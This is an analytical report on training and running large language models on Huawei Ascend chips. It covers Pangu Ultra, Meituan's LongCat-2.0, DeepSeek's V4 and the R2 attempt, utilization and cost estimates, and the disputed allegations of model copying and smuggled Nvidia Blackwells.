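Failures also become routine. CloudMatrix has 18 optical transceivers per chip, and at that ratio 8,192 chips would need about 147,000. If 1% of transceivers failed each year, a rate used here only for illustration, CloudMatrix would lose one roughly every five days and the 8,192-chip system would lose four a day. A training run at that scale has to keep going when parts of the network fail.

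Power use would be around 15 megawatts, based on Epoch AI's projection for a future Huawei data center building with the same chips. That is about as much as 26 CloudMatrix systems use.

### Horinger: Ascends in use at scale

That building is in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei already runs one of its largest known AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the site has 910Bs and 910Cs equivalent to 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion.

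If all the chips were 910Cs, there would be about 105,000 of them. At 40% utilization, they could match GPT-4's estimated training compute in about eight days, if chips in different buildings could work together on one run.

The site has grown quickly:

| Date | Event | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins | 0 |
| June 2025 | First AI building in operation | 19,000 |
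| May 2026 | Second in operation | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Third in operation | 81,000 |
| December 2026 | Fourth expected | 104,000 |
| February 2028 | Fifth expected, with Ascend 950s | 141,000 |

Epoch AI works much of this out from satellite images. Colored streaks on a cooling tower indicate that its fans are spinning and the building is running, and Epoch roughly estimates the building's power use from the amount of cooling equipment. It combines this with company statements and what it knows about the available chips.

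This is good evidence that the buildings exist and are operating. The chip count is less certain, because you can't tell from spinning fans how many racks inside are full. For the fifth building, Epoch AI starts from a reported capacity of 100,000 chips and assumes that 76% of it will be in use, the reported average for the surrounding area.

### CANN, and what it takes to run a model on Ascend

How much useful work these chips do also depends on software. Most AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software layer, which provides a tested routine for almost every operation a model needs. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, includes the driver that controls the chip, a runtime that manages memory and schedules work, and libraries of routines for calculation and for communication between chips. Its graph engine combines or reorders steps across a whole model to make it run faster.

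Developers usually write in PyTorch, the most common framework for building models, rather than directly in CANN. An adapter translates each PyTorch operation into a CANN routine. This works well when the routine exists and someone has tested it in combination with the other routines being used. Zuo and colleagues call moving existing work to Ascend "almost friction-free".

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes a very different experience. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 devices. Yu used one version to grade the answers of 20 other language models and the other to answer questions about images. Both ran on vLLM, a popular program for running models, through an Ascend add-on.

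The add-on needed 12 changes to its source code before both models worked. Several faults came from combinations of features that nobody seems to have tested. For example, the image model was too large for the usual way of dividing it, so Yu also had to split its layers between two groups of devices. This exposed a bug that corrupted the model's output without causing a crash. Other faults appeared only with the first real request, after the server had started normally.

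Yu also had to turn off features that would have made the models faster, because they gave wrong results or crashed. Under sustained load the devices sometimes failed with memory errors, and the error codes were little help in finding the cause. A separate program checked the server every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

Performance was also disappointing. The grading model worked fastest with about four streams of requests. With six, dozens of requests piled up and each stream slowed to about a fifth of its earlier speed.

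Both models eventually worked correctly, and the image model matched or beat its reference scores. Yu concludes that the hardware is capable but that the main cost of using it is engineering time rather than the price of the chips. The study covers only one server, one version of the add-on and two unusually demanding models, with no matching test on Nvidia chips. Some of the trouble may have come from the models being new, and later software versions may fix many of the bugs.

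The results differ partly because Huawei's engineers wrote new routines specifically for R1, including ones that let a chip's vector units write directly into another chip's memory, while a university team has to use what is already in the library. A large Chinese AI lab would be somewhere in between, because it has skilled engineers and often gets direct help from Huawei. Training is harder than inference, since a fault that restarts one server during inference can halt thousands of chips in a training run.

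## Trained from scratch on Ascend: iFlytek, Huawei's Pangu and Meituan

Despite these difficulties, at least three companies report training large language models from scratch on Chinese chips, starting from random parameters instead of an existing model's. iFlytek and Huawei say they used Ascend chips, while Meituan has not named its supplier. iFlytek has published little about its run, but Huawei has described two of its own in detail. Meituan's run is by far the largest.

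### iFlytek's Spark

iFlytek, a speech-recognition company in Hefei, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019. In 2023 it began working with Huawei to move its language models to Ascend. According to 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026), Huawei assigned several hundred people to the project, and at its peak more than a thousand engineers were working at iFlytek's headquarters. They built Feixing-1, a cluster of about 10,000 Ascends, and iFlytek released its Spark V3.5 model in January 2024.

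Huawei trained PanGu-α on 2,048 Ascend 910s in 2021 (Tech Buzz China, 2026, *The Month China Closed the AI Stack*), and the largest version had 200 billion parameters. It therefore has a better claim than iFlytek's V3.5 to be the first model of the 100-billion-parameter class trained on a Chinese cluster, which is how 数智前线 describes V3.5. iFlytek's project was new in the size of its cluster.

At the launch, iFlytek said that V3.5 had overtaken GPT-4 Turbo in language understanding and mathematics and reached 96% of its performance in programming. This was the company's own comparison, so it is weak evidence that V3.5 was a GPT-4-class model. If Feixing-1 used 910Bs at 30% utilization, it would have needed 200 to 275 days to match GPT-4's estimated training compute. iFlytek almost certainly had less time than that, so V3.5 could only have matched GPT-4's performance by using compute more efficiently.

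In October 2024 iFlytek announced a second cluster, Feixing-2, with about 30,000 Ascend chips. The cluster's first three phases were fully in service by June 2026, and iFlytek is using them to work on trillion-parameter sparse models.

### Pangu Ultra: a dense model on 8,192 Ascends

Huawei has published much more about its own models. *Pangu Ultra* (Pangu Team, 2025) describes a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters, in this case 135 billion, for every token. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascends, which gives a training compute of:

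6 × (135 × 10^9) × (13.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and three times the compute of DeepSeek-V3.

Each server held eight chips with 64 gigabytes of memory apiece, which suggests they were 910Bs. Huawei reports a utilization of 52%. At that rate, the run would have taken 73 to 98 days, depending on the version of the 910B and not counting interruptions. It would have taken longer if Huawei reached 52% only partway through.

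**Keeping the training stable.** Each layer of a language model adds a correction to the signal that passes through it. In a model with 94 layers, small irregularities can build up and cause loss spikes, sudden jumps in the training error. A bad spike can do lasting damage to the model.

Most models rescale the signal before each block of a layer. Pangu Ultra also rescales each block's output, using a factor that the model adjusts during training. The factor starts at:

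starting factor = c / √(number of layers)

The constant c is 0.283 for attention blocks and 0.432 for the others, so with 94 layers the factors start at about 0.03 and 0.04. Each layer therefore makes only small changes at first. Huawei also set the initial parameters to random values with about a ninth of the usual spread for a model of this width.

To test the rescaling, Huawei trained two models with 13 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each. The model with the usual design had large spikes during training and averaged 0.42 on English tests. The rescaled model trained much more smoothly and averaged 0.45. A smaller model with 94 layers still had spikes when Huawei rescaled the outputs without adjusting for depth. The full run had no spikes. These methods should work just as well on Nvidia chips, so they are better evidence of Huawei's skill at training models than of the Ascend's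 capabilities.

To raise utilization, Huawei split the cluster into 128 groups of 64 chips. Each group held a full copy of the model and worked on different data. Within a group, the model's layers were divided into a pipeline of eight stages. Each stage ran on one server, whose eight chips shared the work of each layer. DeepSeek had avoided splitting individual layers across chips on its H800s because of their slower links.

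Chips in a pipeline sit idle while the first batch works its way through and again while the last one finishes. With p stages and n batches, the idle share of the time is:

idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + n)

Huawei used 2,048 text sequences per training step for most of the run, or 16 for each copy of the model. With eight stages and one sequence per batch, the chips would be idle 7/23 of the time, or about 30%. Huawei then gave each chip six smaller pieces from different parts of the model instead of one large piece, which divided the waiting time by six and reduced the idle share to 6.8%.

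With this schedule and some balancing of the work, utilization reached about 43%. Huawei raised it to 52% by rewriting routines for the Ascend. One breaks large multiplications into small parts, so that chips can send finished parts while they calculate the next. Others combine several operations into one, so the chips read and write memory less often. The relative improvement from these routines was about 21%, though the paper gives it as 9%, which is the difference in percentage points.

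A utilization of 52% is higher than V3's 35% to 44%. Dense models are easier to run efficiently because they don't have to send tokens to experts on other chips. The 52% figure also depends on which of the 910B's published peak speeds Huawei assumed.

Before chat training, Pangu Ultra scored 85.4 on MMLU, against 84.4 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 87.1 for V3. Some of its other scores look odd. It scored 97.0 on RACE-High, a reading test from Chinese school exams, while the three models Huawei compared it with scored between 50 and 57. But it scored far below all three on DROP, another reading test. Huawei may have scored the tests differently, or the model's training data may have resembled some of them, since the last phase of training included large question banks.

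Huawei also trained Pangu Ultra on a lot of text generated by language models. If any of those models were trained or run on Nvidia chips, Pangu Ultra depended indirectly on Nvidia hardware, even though its own training ran on Ascends.

### Pangu Ultra MoE: a sparse model on 6,000 Ascends

Huawei's next large model was closer to what most Chinese labs now build. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Pangu Team, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 39 billion of its 718 billion parameters for each token. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips.

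**Choosing the design by simulation.** Trying many models of this size would have been too expensive, so Huawei wrote a program that predicts how fast a design will run on the 910B. It adds up the time for calculation, memory access and communication, and tries different ways of dividing the model among chips. The engineers used it to compare about 10,000 designs.

In two checks against real runs, the program's predicted times were about 10% too short. A training step of the full model took 17.2 seconds instead of the predicted 15.5. Huawei assumes the error is similar for all designs, in which case it would have little effect on their ranking.

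Like DeepSeek-V3, the winning design has 61 layers, each with 256 experts, of which eight are chosen for each token, plus one more expert that processes every token. The main difference is that it is slightly wider, passing 7,680 numbers between layers for each token instead of 7,168. A wider model does more arithmetic for each byte it moves, which suits the Ascend because its arithmetic is fast relative to its memory and links. Huawei had fixed several of the matching features before the final comparison, so the search is not independent proof that DeepSeek's design was the best.

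Huawei spread the experts of each layer over 32 chips in four servers. Each server sends its tokens only once to each of the other three, where fast internal links carry them to the chips holding the right experts. DeepSeek used a similar scheme for V3.

Like DeepSeek, Huawei also overlapped communication with computation, which hid 95% of the communication time. Another program predicted which experts would be busiest and moved them between chips to balance the load. Huawei credits this with a 10% relative gain in utilization.

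Each chip had only 64 gigabytes of memory, so Huawei couldn't store every intermediate result until it was needed again. The usual solution is to recalculate whole layers, which wastes time. Huawei recalculated only the steps that used a lot of memory but took little time, and moved some other results to the servers' main memory.

These changes and others raised utilization from 18.9% to 30.0%, a relative gain of 58.7%. Of that 58.7%, the memory changes contributed 15.8 points and the overlapping of communication 12.8. The largest contribution, 20.6 points, came from changes involving the ordinary processors that send instructions to the Ascends, which had been too slow to keep the chips busy. Combined routines added the other 9.5 points.

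The 30% figure looks like a generous count. Huawei reports that the cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second. At 6 × 39 billion operations per token, each chip performed about 57 trillion useful operations per second, only 14% to 19% of the 910B's peak. Huawei probably also counted attention operations, which this simple formula omits, perhaps including some that a program can skip. Counting that way raised V3's figure from 35% to 44%, and the effect grows with the length of the training texts.

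Comparing tokens per second is safer. At Huawei's reported speed, training on a trillion tokens takes about 8 days, so training on the 14.8 trillion used for DeepSeek's V3 would take 117 days. DeepSeek did it in 54 days with a third as many chips.

**Comparison with DeepSeek-R1.** Huawei gave both Pangu models further training in step-by-step reasoning, as DeepSeek had done with R1. The table shows Huawei's published comparisons.

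| Test | Pangu Ultra | Pangu Ultra MoE | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 79.8 | 9.3 |
| MATH-500 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 74.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 74.2 | 75.3 | 71.5 | 49.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.5 | 64.3 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 84.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 | 72.6 |

The three Chinese models are effectively tied. Pangu Ultra MoE leads R1 by less than half a problem on the 30-problem AIME. Huawei has an interest in making its chips look good, but even if its models scored 10 points lower on every test, they would still match or beat GPT-4o. By this evidence, Huawei had trained GPT-4-class models on Ascends by the spring of 2025.

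### The allegation that Huawei copied Qwen

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built another model, Pangu Pro MoE, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had just published the model's parameters, so outsiders could examine them. The group measured how widely the attention parameters vary in each layer and compared the two models' patterns. It found a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match.

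Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation, Reuters reported. The lab said it had not made the model by further training another company's model, and that it had followed the license terms for the open-source code it used.

The correlation suggests copying but doesn't prove it, because it compares only a summary of the parameters, and two models with similar designs and training methods could show similar patterns. If the allegation were true, Pangu Pro MoE would not count as a model trained from scratch on Ascend. The comparison did not cover Pangu Ultra or Pangu Ultra MoE. The account of their training also relies on Huawei's word, although the reported numbers of chips and tokens are plausible for the hardware.

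### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan, best known for delivering food, announced a much larger training run on June 30, 2026. It said LongCat-2.0 was the first model with more than a trillion parameters trained and run entirely on Chinese chips, using a cluster of 50,000, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. The company released the model for free commercial use on July 6.

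Meituan has not named its chip supplier, but it was almost certainly Huawei. *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reports that Meituan acknowledged using Huawei's library for communication between chips, and 数智前线 says outright that the cluster consisted of Ascends. Moore Threads and MetaX also announced that their chips support the model (Caixin, *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips*, 2026), but that only means that customers can run it on them.

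It is harder to tell which Ascend chip Meituan used. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, argue that it was the 910B or a similar chip, because Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800. The 910C has 128 gigabytes, more than the H800's 80. But each of its two dies has only 64 gigabytes, and software can treat each die as a separate device, so Meituan's description could also fit the 910C.

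The cluster's layout also suggests that Meituan used 910Cs. Meituan's technical blog, as summarized in Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), describes groups of up to 48 machines joined by fast links. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 48 servers of 910Cs. If Meituan used 910Cs, the "50,000 chips" could be 50,000 packages or 50,000 dies in 25,000 packages.

LongCat-2.0 is evidence that Chinese-designed chips can train a very large model, but not that China can manufacture those chips. The 910Cs that TechInsights took apart contained TSMC dies and Korean memory, although Tech Buzz China relays the view that SMIC made the processors and the Chinese company CXMT made the memory. Even 50,000 packages would need only 100,000 dies, about 3% of what Huawei is thought to have obtained from TSMC.

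**Whether the numbers add up.** LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses an average of only about 48 billion per token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore:

6 × (48 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Despite its size, the model took slightly less compute than Pangu Ultra and about half as much as GPT-4. Meituan said the run took over a month. If that means 35 days, each of the 50,000 devices performed an average of 67 trillion useful operations per second. That is about 18% of a single 910C die's peak, or 9% if Meituan was counting whole packages.

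By the same simple calculation, Huawei's engineers got 57 trillion operations per second out of each chip when they trained Pangu Ultra MoE. The claim is plausible because Meituan needed only 17% more per chip a year later, perhaps with a much better network between servers.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham reach a similar conclusion. They assume that the cluster ran at 30% utilization and made progress 40% to 75% of the time. Their main estimate is 33 days, or about 1.7 million chip-days.

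Meituan's own model card, *LongCat-2.0*, gives the training time as "millions of accelerator-hours", which doesn't match a month on 50,000 chips (36 million hours). If training took only 5 million hours, each chip would have needed to perform 560 trillion useful operations per second, which is impossible for a 910B and unrealistic for a 910C. Meituan may have meant tens of millions of hours, or millions of days.

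Meituan is very unlikely to have started LongCat-2.0 from the parameters of DeepSeek's V4, although the model is almost the same size as V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, and Meituan developed its attention method from one that DeepSeek had published. DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026. Meituan must have finished most of LongCat-2.0's training by then, because an anonymous version had been available to developers for about two months when the company identified the model as its own on June 30.

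The designs also differ. LongCat-2.0 includes experts that do no calculation, so it can use less computation on easy tokens. It also has a table of 135 billion parameters that stores common sequences of tokens.

Meituan's team started adapting its software in July 2023 and met the chip supplier's engineers every week, according to Tech Buzz China, which draws on interviews with people familiar with the project. When the team first tried to use 10,000 chips together, the job failed to start because the amount of memory it requested was too large a number for the scheduling program to store.

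With tens of thousands of chips, random bit flips became common. A bit flip turns a 0 in memory into a 1, or the reverse, and can corrupt a calculation without stopping it. The team wanted its routines to be deterministic, giving exactly the same result every time, because that makes such errors easier to find. Its first deterministic version of one attention routine was 20 to 70 times slower than the standard one, so the team had to redesign it.

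The first complete training run succeeded around February 2024. In 2025 Meituan released a smaller model, LongCat-Flash, trained on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) refers only to "accelerators", so it isn't clear whether that model also used Ascends. LongCat-2.0 took about three times as much compute.

Meituan reports that its model scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 54.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham say independent tests place it lower, near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models. It is far better than the original GPT-4 but was not among the best models of mid-2026.

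Companies have also trained models on Chinese chips other than Ascends. Baidu reportedly trained an important version of its ERNIE 5.1 model on chips from its subsidiary Kunlunxin. In January 2026 Moore Threads and a Beijing research institute trained a model for robots on about a thousand of Moore Threads' chips, though the model had only 8 billion parameters.

### Speed, failures and cost

The table compares the three best-documented runs on Chinese chips with DeepSeek's on H800s. Useful arithmetic is 6 × active parameters × tokens, divided by the number of chips and the length of the run. LongCat-2.0's figure is based on an assumed 35-day run.

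| | DeepSeek-V3 | Pangu Ultra | Pangu Ultra MoE | LongCat-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | 8,192 Ascends | about 6,000 Ascends | 50,000, probably Ascends |
| Design | Sparse | Dense | Sparse | Sparse |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 135 billion | 39 billion | 48 billion |
| Days per trillion tokens | 3.7 | 5.5–7.5 | 8 | about 1 |
| Useful arithmetic per chip (teraFLOP/s) | 343 | 153–208 | 57 | 67 |

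An Ascend did about half as much useful work as an H800 when training a dense model, but only a fifth or a sixth as much with sparse models. The H800's higher peak speed explains a factor of about 2.5 to 3.4 in the sparse-model gap, and its support for 8-bit arithmetic explains some of the rest. Ascends also seem to lose more time to communication and to the many small operations in sparse models.

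This is a serious drawback because Chinese labs rely on sparse models to save compute. Pangu Ultra MoE needs 3.5 times less arithmetic per token than the dense Pangu Ultra, but most of that saving disappeared on Ascend. Each chip processed about 240 tokens per second with the sparse model, compared with an estimated 190 to 260 with the dense one. Huawei said it was working on further improvements, so its newer software may do better.

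There is much less information about hardware failures. Meituan says it completed the run without rollbacks, meaning it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model because training had gone wrong. Chips could still have failed during the run, since a cluster can stop for a broken part, reload its latest save and continue, and Meituan describes an automatic system for handling faults. Pangu Ultra's lack of loss spikes also doesn't show how often its hardware broke down.

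xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, reports that daily failures fell by more than 70% and that utilization was over 30%. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham attribute the improvement in failures to Huawei instead, and point out that it came without a starting figure. A fall from 100 failures a day to 30 would be very different from a fall from 10 to 3.

The utilization figure doesn't show how much time Meituan lost either. If it came from the simple formula and the devices were single 910C dies, the cluster would have made no progress for about 40% of a 35-day run. If Meituan counted operations as generously as Huawei seems to have, it may have lost hardly any time.

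None of the companies has given a cost comparable to DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3, but a rough estimate is possible from Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's data center in Horinger, which cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. If Meituan used 50,000 single dies, its cluster was equal to about 19,000 H100s and would have cost $1.5 billion at that rate. With that cost spread over five years, 35 days of use would come to about $29 million, excluding electricity. At the $2 per hour that DeepSeek assumed for H800s, the same amount of computing would have cost about $16 million. The estimate doubles if Meituan used 50,000 whole 910Cs.

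The full development cost would be much higher. Meituan's engineers spent almost three years making the hardware usable, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham suggest that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. They also say that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appeared in mid-2026 to be reserving Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

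## DeepSeek on Huawei chips: the R2 attempt and V4

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips. In 2025 it reportedly tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips and failed. Its next major model, V4, came out in April 2026 and runs on Ascends. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has said that V4 was also trained entirely on them, although this is widely claimed.

### The R2 attempt

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), three people told the newspaper that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascends after R1's success that January. DeepSeek then ran into persistent technical problems during training. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* adds that Huawei sent engineers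 to help on site, but the team still couldn't complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference.

The newspaper didn't name its sources, and neither company has published an account of what happened, so the number of chips, the type of Ascend, the nature of the faults and the stage of training are unknown. If DeepSeek planned to build R2 on an existing base model, as it had done with R1, the failure may not have involved pre-training.

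Earlier, in June 2025, TechNode (2025) had relayed another explanation for R2's delay from the technology news site The Information, which blamed the shortage of H20s after the US restrictions that spring and said Liang was dissatisfied with the model's performance. Both explanations could be true, because a shortage of H20s would mostly have hurt DeepSeek's customers, many of whom ran R1 on that chip, while trouble with Ascends would have delayed training.

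If the Financial Times is right, the failure probably had more to do with software than with the chips. By the spring of 2025 Huawei had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model much like V3, on Ascends, but it used routines written for those chips, while DeepSeek had tuned its code for Nvidia's. DeepSeek also trains with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C doesn't support natively, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. It has run finished models on the 910C by converting them to 8-bit integers, but rounding errors do more harm in training.

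DeepSeek kept preparing for Chinese hardware. *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (Goldman, 2025) describes V3.1, released in August 2025, as optimized for Chinese chips. The model used a number format intended for chips that weren't yet on sale.

### What DeepSeek's report says about V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), describes two mixture-of-experts models. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash uses 13 billion of 284 billion and trained on 32 trillion. The usual formula gives their training compute:

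V4-Pro: 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Flash: 6 × (13 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Pro therefore took about three times as much compute as V3, and V4-Flash somewhat less than V3.

DeepSeek named the chips that trained V3 and said how many hours they ran. For V4, it described the training settings in similar detail but left out the hardware. The Standard (2026) noted at the launch that DeepSeek had not disclosed which processors it used.

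The report does mention Ascends in a passage on communication between chips. As in V3, the chips have to send each token to its experts and collect the results. V4 divides the experts into small groups, which DeepSeek calls waves. While a chip computes one wave, it receives the tokens for the next and sends back the results of the previous one. DeepSeek tested this scheme on both Nvidia chips and Ascends. It was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as good versions without the overlap for ordinary inference, and up to 1.96 times as fast for work that needs quick responses, such as generating answers during reinforcement learning.

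Many people have read more into this passage than it supports. All the speedups are for running the model, not training it. A communication scheme that works on a chip could still be a small part of what training on that chip would need. DeepSeek also released only the Nvidia version of the code.

The report does help explain why V4 suits Huawei's large systems. Each time a token visits an expert in V4-Pro, the chips perform 6 × h × d operations and move 3 × h bytes. Here h is the width of the signal between layers, and d is the width inside the expert, 3,072. Dividing one by the other gives:

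operations per byte moved = 6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144

A chip can hide all this communication if its peak computing speed divided by its link speed is no higher than 6,144 FLOP per byte. For a 910C in a CloudMatrix 384, with about 758 teraFLOP/s and 350 gigabytes per second in each direction, the ratio is about 2,200. For an H800 sending data over its 50-gigabyte-per-second network card, it is nearly 20,000. Nvidia's Blackwell racks are also well under the limit, so the design isn't evidence that DeepSeek had Ascends in mind for training. Neither is DeepSeek's decision to drop V3's rule that a token could be sent to experts in at most four servers.

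Other details suggest that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips. The report explains how DeepSeek made its training calculations exactly repeatable, and it describes the backward pass (the step that works out how to adjust the parameters) in terms of streaming multiprocessors, the computing units of an Nvidia chip. DeepSeek also compared the output of new routines, bit for bit, with that of handwritten CUDA code. It would have had little reason to write its training routines this way if it had trained V4 entirely on Ascends. These details don't show which generation of Nvidia chip it used, or rule out Ascends for part of the work.

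DeepSeek had serious trouble with loss spikes during training, and restoring an earlier checkpoint did not stop them from recurring. Its report traces the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, so they are not necessarily a sign of unfamiliar hardware. DeepSeek fixed them by changing the training method.

### What Huawei says its chips did

Huawei said its chips did some of V4's training, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026). The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which also draws on Reuters, reports that they did part of the training of V4-Flash.

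V4-Flash accounts for about a fifth of the two models' combined training compute, so even if Ascends had done all of its pre-training, the other four-fifths would be unaccounted for. Huawei may also have meant something much smaller, because "training" can include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating practice data. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham note that Huawei didn't specify the stage, and conclude that the evidence doesn't establish any pre-training on Huawei hardware. Quartz (2026) says the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips is not known.

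DeepSeek's statements about using Nvidia chips are less clear than some reports suggest. Reuters writes that DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips without saying whether they were banned, while The Daily Star says the company did not specify whether it used any for V4. The acknowledgment may refer to earlier models such as V3.

The claim that DeepSeek trained V4 entirely on Ascends probably grew out of the close cooperation between the companies. Huawei announced on launch day that its whole line of Ascend supernodes, systems like the CloudMatrix 384, supported V4. Two months earlier, The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* had reported that American chipmakers did not get the model before its release. DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash because it was short of high-end computing capacity, and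 it expected V4-Pro's price to fall sharply once Ascend 950 supernodes were available in large numbers later in the year. The evidence for Huawei's role in running V4 is good, but none of this concerns how the model was trained.

### The Blackwell allegation

A senior Trump administration official gave a very different account, telling Reuters on February 23, 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia and predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of their use. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The model was presumably V4, although the official expected it to be released within days and V4 came out two months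 later.

The Information had made a similar claim in December 2025, citing six people who said DeepSeek was developing its next major model with several thousand smuggled Blackwells. They said the smugglers first installed the servers in data centers in countries that could buy them, then took them apart and shipped the pieces to China. According to DigiTimes, shell companies in Southeast Asia set up complete data centers that passed inspections by Nvidia's server partners, and couriers then carried the chips across borders in suitcases.

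Nvidia called this far-fetched and said, in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, that it had not "seen any substantiation or received tips" of fake data centers built to deceive it. In that statement, Nvidia didn't directly address whether DeepSeek has Blackwells, and it declined to comment on the official's claim in February. DeepSeek didn't respond to questions on either occasion. China's embassy in Washington criticized export controls in general terms.

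The official was anonymous and offered no evidence, so the statement doesn't settle the matter, although Reuters described it as government confirmation. The government may also have relied on some of the same sources as The Information, so the two accounts might not be independent. The prediction that technical signs would be hidden makes the allegation harder to test, because finding no trace of Blackwells wouldn't disprove it.

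The amount of compute doesn't settle it either. The table shows how long pre-training would take on several possible clusters. The H800 speed comes from V3's training run, the B200 speed assumes 35% utilization, and the Ascend speed is what Huawei achieved with Pangu Ultra MoE.

| Cluster | Useful speed per chip (teraFLOP/s) | Days for V4-Flash | Days for V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s | 343 | 41 | 160 |
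| 10,000 H800s | 343 | 8 | 33 |
| 3,000 B200s | 865 | 11 | 43 |
| 10,000 Ascend 910Bs | 57 | 51 | 197 |

Several thousand Blackwells would have been more than enough for V4-Pro, as would the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek and High-Flyer had by early 2025. Ascends could have handled V4-Flash in a reasonable time if the software worked, so Huawei's claim about that model is plausible. DeepSeek most likely trained V4 mainly on Nvidia chips, with some help from Ascends on V4-Flash. No one has proved that the Nvidia chips included smuggled Blackwells.

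### Post-training V4 on Ascends

In July 2026 a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute published a much better-documented case of training V4 on Ascends. *SLAI T-Rex* (AI Training Platform Team, 2026) describes training DeepSeek's finished models further on 910Cs in CloudMatrix 384 systems. The team adjusted all of the models' parameters, which requires far more memory and communication than the common shortcut of training a small add-on.

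The team wanted to make V4 better at operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. It first trained the models on more text about the field, then on 10,000 worked examples that it had partly checked with software that solves such problems. V4-Pro's average score on four tests rose from 70.16% to 77.33%, and V4-Flash's rose from about 60.5% to 71.81%.

The publicly available recipe for training V4-Pro on Ascends achieved only 11.67% utilization. The team found that communication took up 52.2% of the chips' working time. Nearly half of that went into combining results among chips that shared a layer or held copies of the model, and more than a third into passing data between pipeline stages. Sending tokens to experts, the main communication problem for DeepSeek on its H800s, took only 7.6% of the total. The team attributes this low share to the fast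 network that joins CloudMatrix's chips.

V4's attention method was also a problem on the Ascend. To save work on long texts, the method selects a small part of the earlier text for each token and computes attention only over that part. These steps took about a quarter of the computing time, more than all the large matrix multiplications together, although they involve little arithmetic. The chip spent most of that time finding scattered pieces of data and moving them into its small buffers, while its fast matrix unit sat idle.

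The team changed how it divided the model among chips, improved the coordination between the Ascends and the CPUs that direct them, and rewrote the slowest routines. It rewrote some of these with AuraKernel, an AI agent that writes Ascend code and tests it repeatedly. A mathematical solver helps the agent choose how to split the data into blocks that fit the chip's buffers.

Together these changes raised utilization to 34.22%, a 2.93-fold gain. The gain was this large partly because the starting point was so poor, and a lab without such a team would get the slower version. Still, 34.22% of the 910C's 16-bit peak is about 259 teraFLOP/s, three-quarters of what each H800 achieved in V3's pre-training. It is also far above the 57 teraFLOP/s for Pangu Ultra MoE, though the two figures may not count operations in the same way.

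The paper's test of long-term stability used 128 chips. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* cites the Shenzhen city government as saying that the group, which included Huawei, used at least 1,000. Both figures could be correct if the stability test used only part of the cluster, but then the published evidence of stability covers at most about an eighth of the cluster.

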